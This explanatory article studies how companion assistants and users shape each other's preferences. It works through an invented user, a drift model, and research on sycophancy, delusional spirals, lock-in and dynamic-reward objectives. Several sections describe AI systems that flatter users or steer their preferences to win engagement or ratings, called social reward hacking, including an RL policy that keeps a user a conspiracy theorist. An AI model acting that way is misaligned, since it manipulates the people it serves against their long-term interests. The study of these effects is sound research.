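# Mutual Preference Shaping Between Users and Long-Lived Companion Assistants

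## What does it mean for a user and an assistant to shape each other's preferences?

A companion assistant is a conversational AI that one person uses regularly over months or years, for personal as well as practical matters. It usually has persistent memory, which means it keeps information about the user between conversations. It uses this information for personalisation, adapting its replies to what it knows or infers about that user. Mutual preference shaping occurs when the user's choices alter the assistant's replies and those replies alter what the user later chooses. The topic belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on people's goals and interests. Alignment researchers often take a person's wants as given and study how well a system serves them, but when someone has used an assistant for years, its replies may have produced some of those wants.

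### One user over three years

Take an invented user, Nora, who is thirty-one and starts using an assistant in January. In the first month she mentions that work has worn her out, and on three Fridays running she asks for something to do and picks the film at home over the concert. The assistant stores a note: "prefers quiet evenings". From then on, most of its ideas for a free evening involve soup, a novel or an early night. In the second year Nora changes jobs and has to be up at six. By the end of the third year she takes up nine in ten of the assistant's suggestions, has lost touch with the two friends who used to drag her to gigs, and describes herself as a homebody. The note from the first month fits her perfectly. (Three years is an extrapolation. The longest studies of real users run to about one.)

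Was the note right when the assistant stored it? Several quite different histories would leave the same trail of messages.

Perhaps Nora had always preferred staying home. She may have been turning down concerts since university, in which case the assistant inferred an existing preference from the three Fridays, and its later suggestions only saved her some time.

Perhaps she discovered a preference. Her friends always had plans on Fridays, so she had never spent one alone with a book until the assistant suggested it, and she liked it better than the gigs.

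The job may instead have caused the change, since someone who gets up at six goes out less, with or without an assistant. Several such changes tend to happen at once. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users whose preferences change, simulates users on the assumption that a career change can alter working habits, commuting and financial priorities together. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes slower causes, such as ageing and personality changes, which can alter a person's higher-level goals while they are still using the same assistant.

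The last possibility is that the assistant's suggestions changed Nora's preferences. In that first January, she would have enjoyed the concert about as much as the film. But the assistant rarely proposed concerts, so she rarely went to them. The friendships that made concerts fun lapsed, and she came to prefer staying in. In this case, the note became true because the assistant acted on it.

A real Nora's history would probably combine all of these. The mix matters because the same nine-in-ten acceptance rate is a success in the first history and a much more doubtful one in the last.

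### Preferences, beliefs and values

A preference is a disposition to choose or favour one thing over another, and it differs from a belief about facts. If the assistant wrongly tells Nora that the last tram leaves at ten and she stays in for that reason, it has changed her belief but not how she likes to spend her evenings. She would go out if she had the right timetable. Preferences and beliefs are harder to distinguish when the belief is vaguer, such as "concerts leave me exhausted", and nobody tests it.

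A value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations. A preference for staying in on Fridays is too narrow to be a value. If Nora's values had changed, we should also see differences in areas such as how she handles money or which jobs she applies for. The claim that an assistant can shift values therefore needs evidence beyond shifts in everyday preferences.

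Two more terms separate the causes of change. Natural change is the change in a person's preferences that would have happened without the assistant. An induced shift is the difference between the person's preferences with the assistant and what they would have been without it. Some made-up numbers help. Suppose that at the start Nora would choose to stay in on 50% of her free evenings, and that after three years with the assistant the figure is 80%. Suppose also that without the assistant the new job alone would have taken her to 65%. Then the change splits in two:

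observed change (80 − 50) = natural change (65 − 50) + induced shift (80 − 65)

Half of the thirty-point change comes from the job and half from the assistant. Nora's friends can see the 50 and the 80, but nobody can observe the 65 she would have had if she had never opened the app.

The sum also shows that an assistant can affect a preference even when no change is visible. Suppose that Nora stayed in during that first January only because she was exhausted, and that without the assistant she would have recovered and dropped to 30%. With it she remains at 50%. The observed change is zero, but the natural change is minus twenty points and the induced shift is plus twenty. This is lock-in, where earlier preferences persist although they would otherwise have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises this worry about assistants that learn only from a user's history,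 because they give all the weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to historical preferences left the population worse off, though updating the assistant's model of the user faster might offset part of the loss.

"Induced shift" is a causal term and doesn't imply blame. If Nora would never have found her liking for solitary reading without the assistant, the discovery counts as an induced shift, just as it would if a friend had lent her the book. It is a discovery, rather than a taste the assistant manufactured, if she would have arrived at the same place had she been able to try everything. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes something close to this as the ideal meaning of "natural" preference change. It describes how preferences would develop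 in a user who had access to all the content and the capacity to take it in, while acknowledging that no such user exists. Even ordinary natural change is poorly documented. *HorizonBench* points out that long-running studies of how people change over the life course follow broad personality traits and don't record the everyday preferences that an assistant serves.

### Why a satisfied user proves little

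Developers commonly train and test assistants against people's approval, and *Long-term Measurements* observes that the usual methods assume the preferences behind that approval stay fixed. If preferences can change, a system can score well either by finding what the person wants or by changing the person to want what it offers. A score that counts only present satisfaction doesn't distinguish between the two. In the extreme case, Carroll and colleagues write, a recommender system (a program that chooses what appears in a feed) could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still be "performing well" as long as the user stayed engaged.

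Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences change in response to a recommender. Each user's preference is a direction in a space of possible content, and an item's value to the user depends on how closely it lines up with that direction. Users drift over time towards preferences that they expect the system to serve well, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. In some regions of the space, users also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, while another used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole run. The researchers then scored the items users had picked against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under a recommender that chose at random,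 which stood in for natural change.

| Preferences used for scoring | Step-by-step recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system scored much better on the measure that a company would normally track. But its picks had about zero value when judged by users' earlier preferences, and negative value when judged by the preferences they would have developed without it. The step-by-step system pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so a system can have this effect without planning ahead.

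It is unclear how much this result tells us about Nora. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that there was something to gain by changing people's preferences, and they say that real settings may not have that property. Their simulated users also choose from lists and never hold a conversation. The simulation does show that the two kinds of score can diverge widely without any sign of it in the engagement figures.

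### Where the question came from

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, extended the problem from feeds to relationships. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning AI systems with human goals while accounting for how the AI and the user's social and psychological world influence each other. In this setting, they write, "preferences and perceptions evolve through mutual influence". They chose "socioaffective" as a counterpart to "sociotechnical", the label for research on how AI and institutions, markets and cultures shape each other. They want the same attention given to the relationship between one person and one assistant.

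Kirk and colleagues describe ordinary alignment as having two parts: a reward function, which represents what the human wants, and a reward signal, which is the feedback on whether the system is delivering it. A long relationship can change either. If Nora comes to like quiet evenings more, the reward function has changed. If her tastes stay the same but she has grown fond of the assistant and rates its duller ideas more kindly, the signal has changed. Either change makes alignment what they call a "non-stationary target".

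Kirk and colleagues, writing in 2025, credit earlier work for the idea that a system might influence the preferences it serves. That work includes Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI and human control, which describes nudging people towards preferences that are easier to fulfil as a way of cheating on the task. Kirk and colleagues add that a relationship makes the influence stronger. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and a user may feel indebted to an assistant or want to please it, which hardly anyone feels about a video feed. They define "social reward hacking" as using social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. "Another cosy Friday for us?" might be a small example, if replies like that get more approval in training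 than a plain list of options. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Kirk and colleagues think the unintended cases may be the most worrying because there is no adversary to look out for.

All of these claims rest on argument rather than measurement. Kirk and colleagues themselves note that there had been little empirical study of how AI shapes preferences.

### What "mutual" does and does not mean

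"Mutual" here means only that the user and the assistant causally influence each other. It doesn't require each of them to want something. The process changes what Nora is disposed to choose. On the assistant's side, it may only add a line of stored text and alter the mix of suggestions, leaving the underlying model, which also serves many other people, unchanged. Kirk and colleagues consider it "largely irrelevant" whether the AI feels that it is in a relationship, because the user's perception of one is what matters.

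*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how users and chatbots shape each other, adapting a theory of child development to chatbots with memory. Users shape the chatbot deliberately, through ratings and settings, and unintentionally, through the topics they drop and the answers they ask it to redo. Meanwhile, users adapt to the chatbot as they learn which phrasings work and what it is bad at. Eventually the exchanges become routine as the chatbot offers possibilities, the user picks some, and the range narrows. By interaction 500, the earlier exchanges have helped shape the chatbot and have also changed the user somewhat.

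This is, by its own description, a framework for organising research, and it covers more than preferences. Learning how to phrase a request is a gain in skill, and Nora could become very good at it without wanting anything new. Routine comes closer to shaping preferences, because a narrower range of offers gives her fewer chances to find out what else she might like. The loop model in the next section addresses whether this narrowing reinforces itself.

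Fabes and colleagues stress that the company running the assistant also alters the relationship through model updates, prices and content policies, often without the user noticing. After Nora and her assistant have spent three years adapting to each other, the company can replace the assistant's adaptations overnight, while Nora will still be adapted to the old assistant.

### How many people this concerns

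Estimates vary widely, mostly because surveys ask about different things, and the narrowest questions get the smallest numbers. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the figure for emotional support was one in five among adults under 30.

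*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found far more use, with 27% of internet-using US adults turning to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. This category is broad. Newsday notes that it includes people looking for entertainment as well as those seeking relationship advice, romantic chat or company when alone. Within this group, 31% considered the chatbot a friend, and 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. Nearly half regularly used two or more bots or personalities, which complicates treating the relationship as one between a person and a single assistant.

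Younger people report even more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% said they had asked AI for advice and 33% said they had used it as a companion.

How often people use AI for companionship or support matters more for this topic than whether they have ever tried it, and the best figures are British. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a product made for companionship. Nora, who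 uses an all-purpose assistant, is more typical than someone with a purpose-built virtual partner.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports that users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of a large sample of conversations from March and April 2026. They asked most often about health, careers, relationships and money. But the researchers could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom those people would have asked instead.

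## How can adapting to a user become a self-confirming loop?

In the last of Nora's possible histories, the note "prefers quiet evenings" became true because the assistant acted on it. In a self-confirming loop like this, the assistant shifts the user's preferences towards its assumptions about them, then treats the changed preferences as proof that those assumptions were right.

A small model can illustrate how far this could go. Its parameters are invented, so its numbers show how the parts of a loop interact but don't predict what happens to real users.

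### The model

Put Nora's preference on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means that she would go out on every free evening and 100 means that she would always stay in. Call her preference x and the assistant's picture of it m. Every week, both change:

change in m = β(x − m)

change in x = α(m + g − x) + c(x₀ − x)

Four quantities control the movement:

- β, the tracking rate, is the share of the gap between picture and preference that the assistant closes in a week.
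- α, the susceptibility, is the share of the distance to the assistant's suggestions that the user covers in a week.
- g, the tilt, is how far the suggestions lean beyond the picture. With a picture of 60 and a tilt of 5, Nora gets suggestions that would suit someone at 65.
- c, the anchor, is how strongly the rest of her life pulls her back towards x₀, the preference she started with.

Nothing in the model moves x₀, so natural change is zero and the whole distance between x and x₀ counts as induced shift.

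### Agreement does not show who moved

Start without a tilt or an anchor (g = c = 0). The gap between x and m then shrinks by a fraction α + β each week. Meanwhile the sum βx + αm never changes, because the user's step towards the assistant, multiplied by β, exactly cancels the assistant's step towards the user, multiplied by α. Once the gap has closed, x and m equal the same number, and that number must be

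(βx₀ + αm₀) / (α + β)

This is a weighted average of the two starting points, and the side that moves more slowly gets the larger weight.

Suppose Nora starts at 40 and the assistant wrongly puts her at 60. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.3, they meet at 41.25, almost entirely because the assistant has corrected its mistake. If both rates are 0.1, they meet at 50, and Nora has moved ten points towards the assistant's mistaken estimate. In either case the gap falls below one point within fourteen weeks, and the assistant's estimate is close to perfect from then on. Someone who saw only the final agreement couldn't tell whether the assistant had learned Nora's preference or pulled her halfway to its own mistake. They would also need to know where Nora started and where she would have gone on her own.

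### A small tilt keeps the user moving

Now suppose the assistant starts with a perfect picture of Nora's preferences (m₀ = x₀), with α = 0.02, β = 0.3, a tilt of 5 and no anchor. The first week's suggestions suit someone five points further along the scale, and Nora moves a fiftieth of that distance, or 0.1 points. The assistant updates its picture in response, and its next suggestions lean five points beyond the new picture. Both soon drift at a steady αβg/(α + β) points a week, here about 0.09, which adds up to 4.9 points in a year and 14.6 in three.

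The assistant's error stays near 0.3 points throughout, so anyone who checked its estimate of Nora's preferences against her actual ones would find it almost exactly right every week. Even the small remaining error is misleading, because the estimate always trails slightly behind her preferences, which makes it seem that she is leading and the assistant is following.

The drift can continue because the assistant keeps updating its picture of Nora. If it never did (β = 0), its suggestions would stay five points from where she started, and she would move 3.3 points in the first year, a total of 4.8 after three years, and never more than 5. Keeping the picture up to date is normally good, but when the assistant's suggestions have a tilt, updating also shifts them further in the direction she is already moving.

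An anchor stops the drift at the point where the pull of the rest of her life balances the pull of the suggestions, which is αg/c points from the start. Weaker anchors allow much larger shifts, but these take years to appear:

| Anchor (c) | Shift after one year | Shift after three years | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 20 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 14.6 | keeps growing |

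These three cases look much alike at one year, which is roughly the limit of existing studies. Everything in the later columns is extrapolation. In the model, a modest shift after twelve months could be nearly finished or barely begun, so extrapolating from it could overestimate or underestimate the eventual change.

An anchor also undoes the effect of a wrong first impression. Without a tilt, any anchor above zero eventually brings both Nora and the assistant back to her starting point, but with α and β at 0.1 and c at 0.02, half of the leftover shift remains after more than a year.

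### Older models of opinion change

The equations are a two-member version of models that sociologists and mathematicians have long used for groups. In DeGroot's 1974 model, each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other members' opinions. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) notes that this averaging can explain how a group reaches consensus. Without a tilt or an anchor, Nora and her assistant are a DeGroot group of two, and the point where they meet is the group's consensus.

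Real groups often go on disagreeing, however. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, accounted for this by letting the conditions that formed people's first opinions keep influencing them at every later step. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which the weight of those conditions goes to zero. The overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes this lasting influence as a private, innate opinion that stays fixed while the opinion a person expresses changes. Nora's equation has this form, with x₀ as the innate opinion, but the assistant's equation is pure DeGroot because it has no innate opinion. If there is no tilt, Nora's innate opinion determines where the pair ends up.

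*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds something like a tilt to these models. In its simulations, AI agents exchange opinions in words, and the wording distorts the opinions a little differently for each model family. GPT models exaggerated in both directions, a Llama model shifted everything downwards, and a Claude model amplified the negative side. Groups of pliable, DeGroot-style agents compounded the one-sided distortions into a confident but wrong consensus. When the same models were anchored to their initial stance, the groups stayed close to the theory's predictions. People may be harder or easier to move than these programs, but the pattern matches the one in the table above.

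### What could produce a tilt or weaken an anchor

Besides these default leanings, another source of tilt is sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people whose conversations had turned delusional. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Their replies often rephrased what the user had said and then extrapolated from it, which is a clear form of tilt. These were unusually bad cases, so we can't assume the same rate in ordinary use. The milder equivalent for Nora would be an assistant that answers "I might stay in tonight" with praise for how well she knows herself.

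A limited set of suggestions can tilt a user's preferences even without flattery. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) presents the closest forerunner of the loop model. Its simulated reader has an opinion between −1 and +1 and a fixed prejudice that works like the anchor. Every news article is at either −1 or +1, and the reader clicks more often on articles near her own view. At an opinion of +0.2, she clicks on 60% of the positive headlines and 40% of the negative ones. The recommender counts clicks and mostly shows the side that has done better, with some random exploration. The reader at +0.2 therefore sees mostly +1 articles, because there are no milder ones. Opinions typically became more extreme, and readers with more extreme opinions clicked more, so the recommender got more clicks as it changed its readers'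 opinions. More random exploration weakened this effect but also reduced clicks. An assistant can avoid this limitation because it can write a suggestion for any taste. But if it always turns "quiet evening" into soup, a novel or an early night, it is giving Nora the equivalent of +1 articles when her preference is only mild.

The two friends who used to drag Nora to gigs were a large part of her anchor. Suppose that losing touch with them lowers c from 0.02 to 0.005. The limit on her drift then rises from 5 points to 20, although the assistant behaves exactly as before. Whether regular use does reduce contact with other people is an empirical question for a later section. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the AI and reduced their willingness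 to repair conflicts with others. In the model's terms, sycophancy could therefore raise α and lower c at once.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that Nora's preferences would change even without the assistant. In real life, the anchor would pull her towards where she would have gone anyway, rather than back to a fixed x₀.

The model's assistant also reads x directly, whereas a real one sees only the user's choices, many of them among options it suggested. If it never mentions concerts, it can't learn that Nora would have said yes to one. Its picture of her could then be off by far more than 0.3 points and still seem accurate, because its own suggestions never test that picture.

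The equations treat susceptibility as constant, but trust goes up and down. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a developer who relies on a coding assistant, grows cautious after some wrong outputs, and relies on it again as it proves reliable. A user can also notice the drift and stop it. Nora might type "no more soup", and neither equation has a term for that. A single scale also can't represent a liking for something she had never tried, or show whether a new taste is a welcome discovery or one the assistant manufactured. No study has measured α or c for people who use companion assistants, so the true yearly drift might be well above 4.9 points, or too small to matter.

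### A loop that Glickman and Sharot ran in pieces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people absorb an AI system's bias. They showed 50 people arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on those 5,000 answers labeled arrays "more sad" 65% of the time. Then 50 new people did the task with the classifier, giving their own answer to each array before seeing the classifier's label. They had answered "more sad" on 49.9% of arrays beforehand, and by the last of six blocks they did so on 61.4%.

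The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and with noisy data a system can predict better by relying on any general bias it finds. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct labels with a three-point bias added, it reproduced the three-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every array as sad. Choices from three Fridays are also noisy data, and an assistant that learns from them might exaggerate in a similar way, though nobody has tested that.

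A chain made only of people didn't amplify the bias. Participants also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI classifier, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. Learning from an AI system can improve judgement when the system is right. In a different task, where people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, but the two had influenced them equally.

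For the loop model, the experiment is good evidence that susceptibility is above zero and that a tilt can arise from training data. It doesn't test tracking, because the people who trained the classifier never saw its answers and the classifier never learned from the people it influenced. The tasks also had correct answers, unlike the choice between a concert and a film, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

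### Chatbots and belief spirals

Recent models of sycophantic chatbots include the full loop, at least for beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, true or false. The sycophantic chatbot has no position on vaccines and aims only to validate the latest message.

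The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer users. This comparison separates the effect of the feedback from that of error alone.

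Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but didn't end them, since it could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user also reduced the spirals without ending them. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much, still spiralled more often than in the baseline with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to detect, and the user discounted it.

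The tilt in the loop model always points the same way, but in Chandra and colleagues' simulations its direction follows the user. All the simulated users began at 50:50, and some became sure of the truth while others became sure of the falsehood. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a similar split between two stable states, one of them delusional. If preferences behave like this, two people as undecided as Nora was in January could end up as a homebody and a regular at gigs, depending on their first few Fridays. This is a big assumption, because the simulations concern facts, and evidence about facts behaves differently from taste.

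Tilt might also grow as the loop runs. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* itself adds an influence from outside the conversation, which plays the same role as the anchor in the loop model.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another and how quickly that effect faded. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next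 reply, but it faded so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger.

The strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse the delusion again, an effect Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel. A chatbot that sticks to what it said before resembles an assistant with a low tracking rate, which in the loop model moves the meeting point towards the assistant's first guess. Persistent memory might carry the same inertia from one conversation into the next, but this extrapolates from effects that Mehta and colleagues measured over conversational turns.

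Their results don't establish cause. One message may predict the next only because something outside the chat, such as a bad week, affects both. The nineteen people had also donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so they may not be typical users. An experiment could establish cause, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) used simulated users instead and found, over 300 simulations, that paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's and vice versa. These simulations are better evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts than of how people do.

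### One model and many users

The loops so far have each involved one user, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a single AI model that learns from many people and advises all of them. It uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant across a whole population and alternatives fade away.

In their mathematical version, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity and keeps gathering evidence about it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. The broadcast already includes users' own opinions, but they treat it as independent information and so count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on again. Something similar would happen to Nora if the assistant inferred from her choices that she was a homebody, told her so, and she took this for an outside opinion.

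In Qiu and colleagues' model, whether the group finds the truth depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means "as trustworthy as my own". With N − 1 users, the group is certain to miss the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, and certain to find it otherwise. A hundred users reach this threshold when both weights are 0.1. With a single user, λ₁λ₂ itself has to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. The model therefore implies that a private loop is harder to start than a shared one. In the loop model, any anchor eventually stops the drift, but above Qiu and colleagues' threshold, even a lifetime of fresh evidence doesn't help, because the double-counted confidence grows faster.

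Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that knew only what the agents had told it. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. On one topic, the agents started evenly balanced and finished at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain averaging would have left them in the middle, so the language models must have introduced a bias at some point.

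The evidence from real use is weaker. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users of one website. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. But variety turned downwards when new model versions arrived, as would be expected if the loop ran through retraining. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred.

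Figures for a whole population can also hide changes in individuals. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) examines whether opinion survey results could stay much the same even if many individuals' opinions changed a lot. In the loop model, if half of the users have a tilt of +5 and the other half have a tilt of −5, every user moves 14.6 points after three years without an anchor, but the average stays the same.

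## If an assistant can change what its user wants, which wants should it serve?

When Nora's assistant suggests another quiet Friday in the third year, it gives her what she now wants. In that first January, she would have enjoyed a concert about as much, and if she had never opened the app, she might now want something different again. Telling the assistant to serve its user's preferences doesn't specify which of these preferences it should serve.

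In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined eight possible answers. They concluded that each one either rewards some influence that people might object to or rules out so much that the assistant can hardly help.

### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function that never changes scores the step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over a horizon of H steps.

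In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, it can. Carroll and colleagues write the process as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of situations the user and assistant can be in, and A is the set of actions the assistant can take.
- Θ is the set of the user's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything about the user that affects how they judge the assistant's actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the user in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves the user in state θ′.
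- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the user would give this step when in state θ.

The assistant's action can therefore change both the situation and the person who judges it. R_θ can also score steps that happen while the user is in a different state, so the model can represent what Nora, as she was in January, would think of her Fridays three years later.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate preferences from the other two. An assistant that cheers Nora up just before she rates it has changed her cognitive state, θ, even though her taste in evenings is the same.

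Carroll and colleagues use a policy of always doing nothing as their baseline, and call the way θ would develop under it the natural evolution. A policy influences the user if it changes the probability of any course of development relative to this baseline. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the user, even as an unintended side effect. The baseline is the weak point, because it's unclear what "doing nothing" means for a companion. It could mean an assistant that stays silent, or no assistant at all.

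### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an assistant can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the assistant does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two Bobs score these actions very differently:

| Who is judging | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
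| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because natural Bob hates it, and each later one scores +100. Over H steps, influence totals 100(H − 1) − 100, while doing nothing totals 10H. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction scores 20. Over three, influence scores 100 and inaction scores 30, and the gap keeps growing. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way.

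A defender of this scoring could reply that the numbers are wrong. If natural Bob really minds losing years to conspiracy theories, he should score that first step at −1,000 or lower, in proportion to what he stands to lose. But then the other Bob could raise his scores too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this bidding would never end. Adding up the rewards also assumes that a point is worth the same to both Bobs, which nobody knows how to check.

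Natural Bob most prefers a policy of never showing the content, while the other Bob most prefers always showing it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best for every version of the person, which means someone has to decide which version's judgement counts.

### Eight answers

A second example shows that different answers fail in different cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he was living as a poet, he would dislike it. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

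| Whose wants count | Best policy for Bob, starting in his natural state | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Present: the user at each step | Influence him, if H is above 2 | Leave him alone |
| Final: the user at the end | Influence him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial: the user at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural: the user as they would have been without the assistant | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
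| Constrained: the user at each step, but without altering the natural evolution | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic: the user now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged: one chosen version of the user | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unanimous: every version must accept the policy | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

**Present wants.** It seems fair to judge each moment by what the user wants at the time. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow this rule, since each click depends on what the user wants then. Bob's case shows the drawback, and the 2022 recommender simulation showed something similar with tastes in content. Treating θ as just another part of the situation doesn't avoid the problem, because the obvious way to score such a process is by the user's current θ, which is the same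 rule.

**Final wants.** People often judge better in hindsight, so we might score everything by the user's final wants. This gives the assistant even more reason to change the user, because earlier objections no longer count. For Bob, influence is now the best policy even with a horizon of one step, since the influenced Bob awards +100, whereas natural Bob would award 10 for inaction. The common way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so a reply can score well by persuading the rater that it is good. Final scoring presumably also explains the odd policy for Derek, because if the assistant stops pushing at the last moment, the Derek who does the scoring is the one who admires poets.

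**Initial wants.** If only the user's initial preferences count, the assistant gains nothing by turning him into someone easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, the policy that best serves those preferences keeps him one, and draws him back in if he happens to recover. Relearning his preferences later may not fix this lock-in, because he will ask for more of the same. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy thought patterns, and keeps encouraging those patterns although he would eventually have questioned them.

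Derek's case shows that serving a person's initial wants can also cause him to lose them. By doing what Derek wanted when he was ambitious, the assistant turns him into a poet who scores every further step at −10. We can construct similar examples in which the later person is as miserable as we like, without lowering the assistant's score.

**Natural wants** are those the user would have developed alone. Scoring by them leaves room for growth, but it still makes Derek a poet, because without the assistant he would have gone on admiring poets from a distance. It also gives no credit for improvement beyond what would have happened anyway, even though producing such improvement is a tutor's job. And nobody can observe how a user would have developed, as with Nora's 65%.

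**Constrained wants.** This rule satisfies the user's present wants but permits only policies that let those wants evolve exactly as they would have without the assistant. It protects both men. In most of the examples, though, the only policy it permits is doing nothing, and a companion that talks to someone every day could hardly meet the condition.

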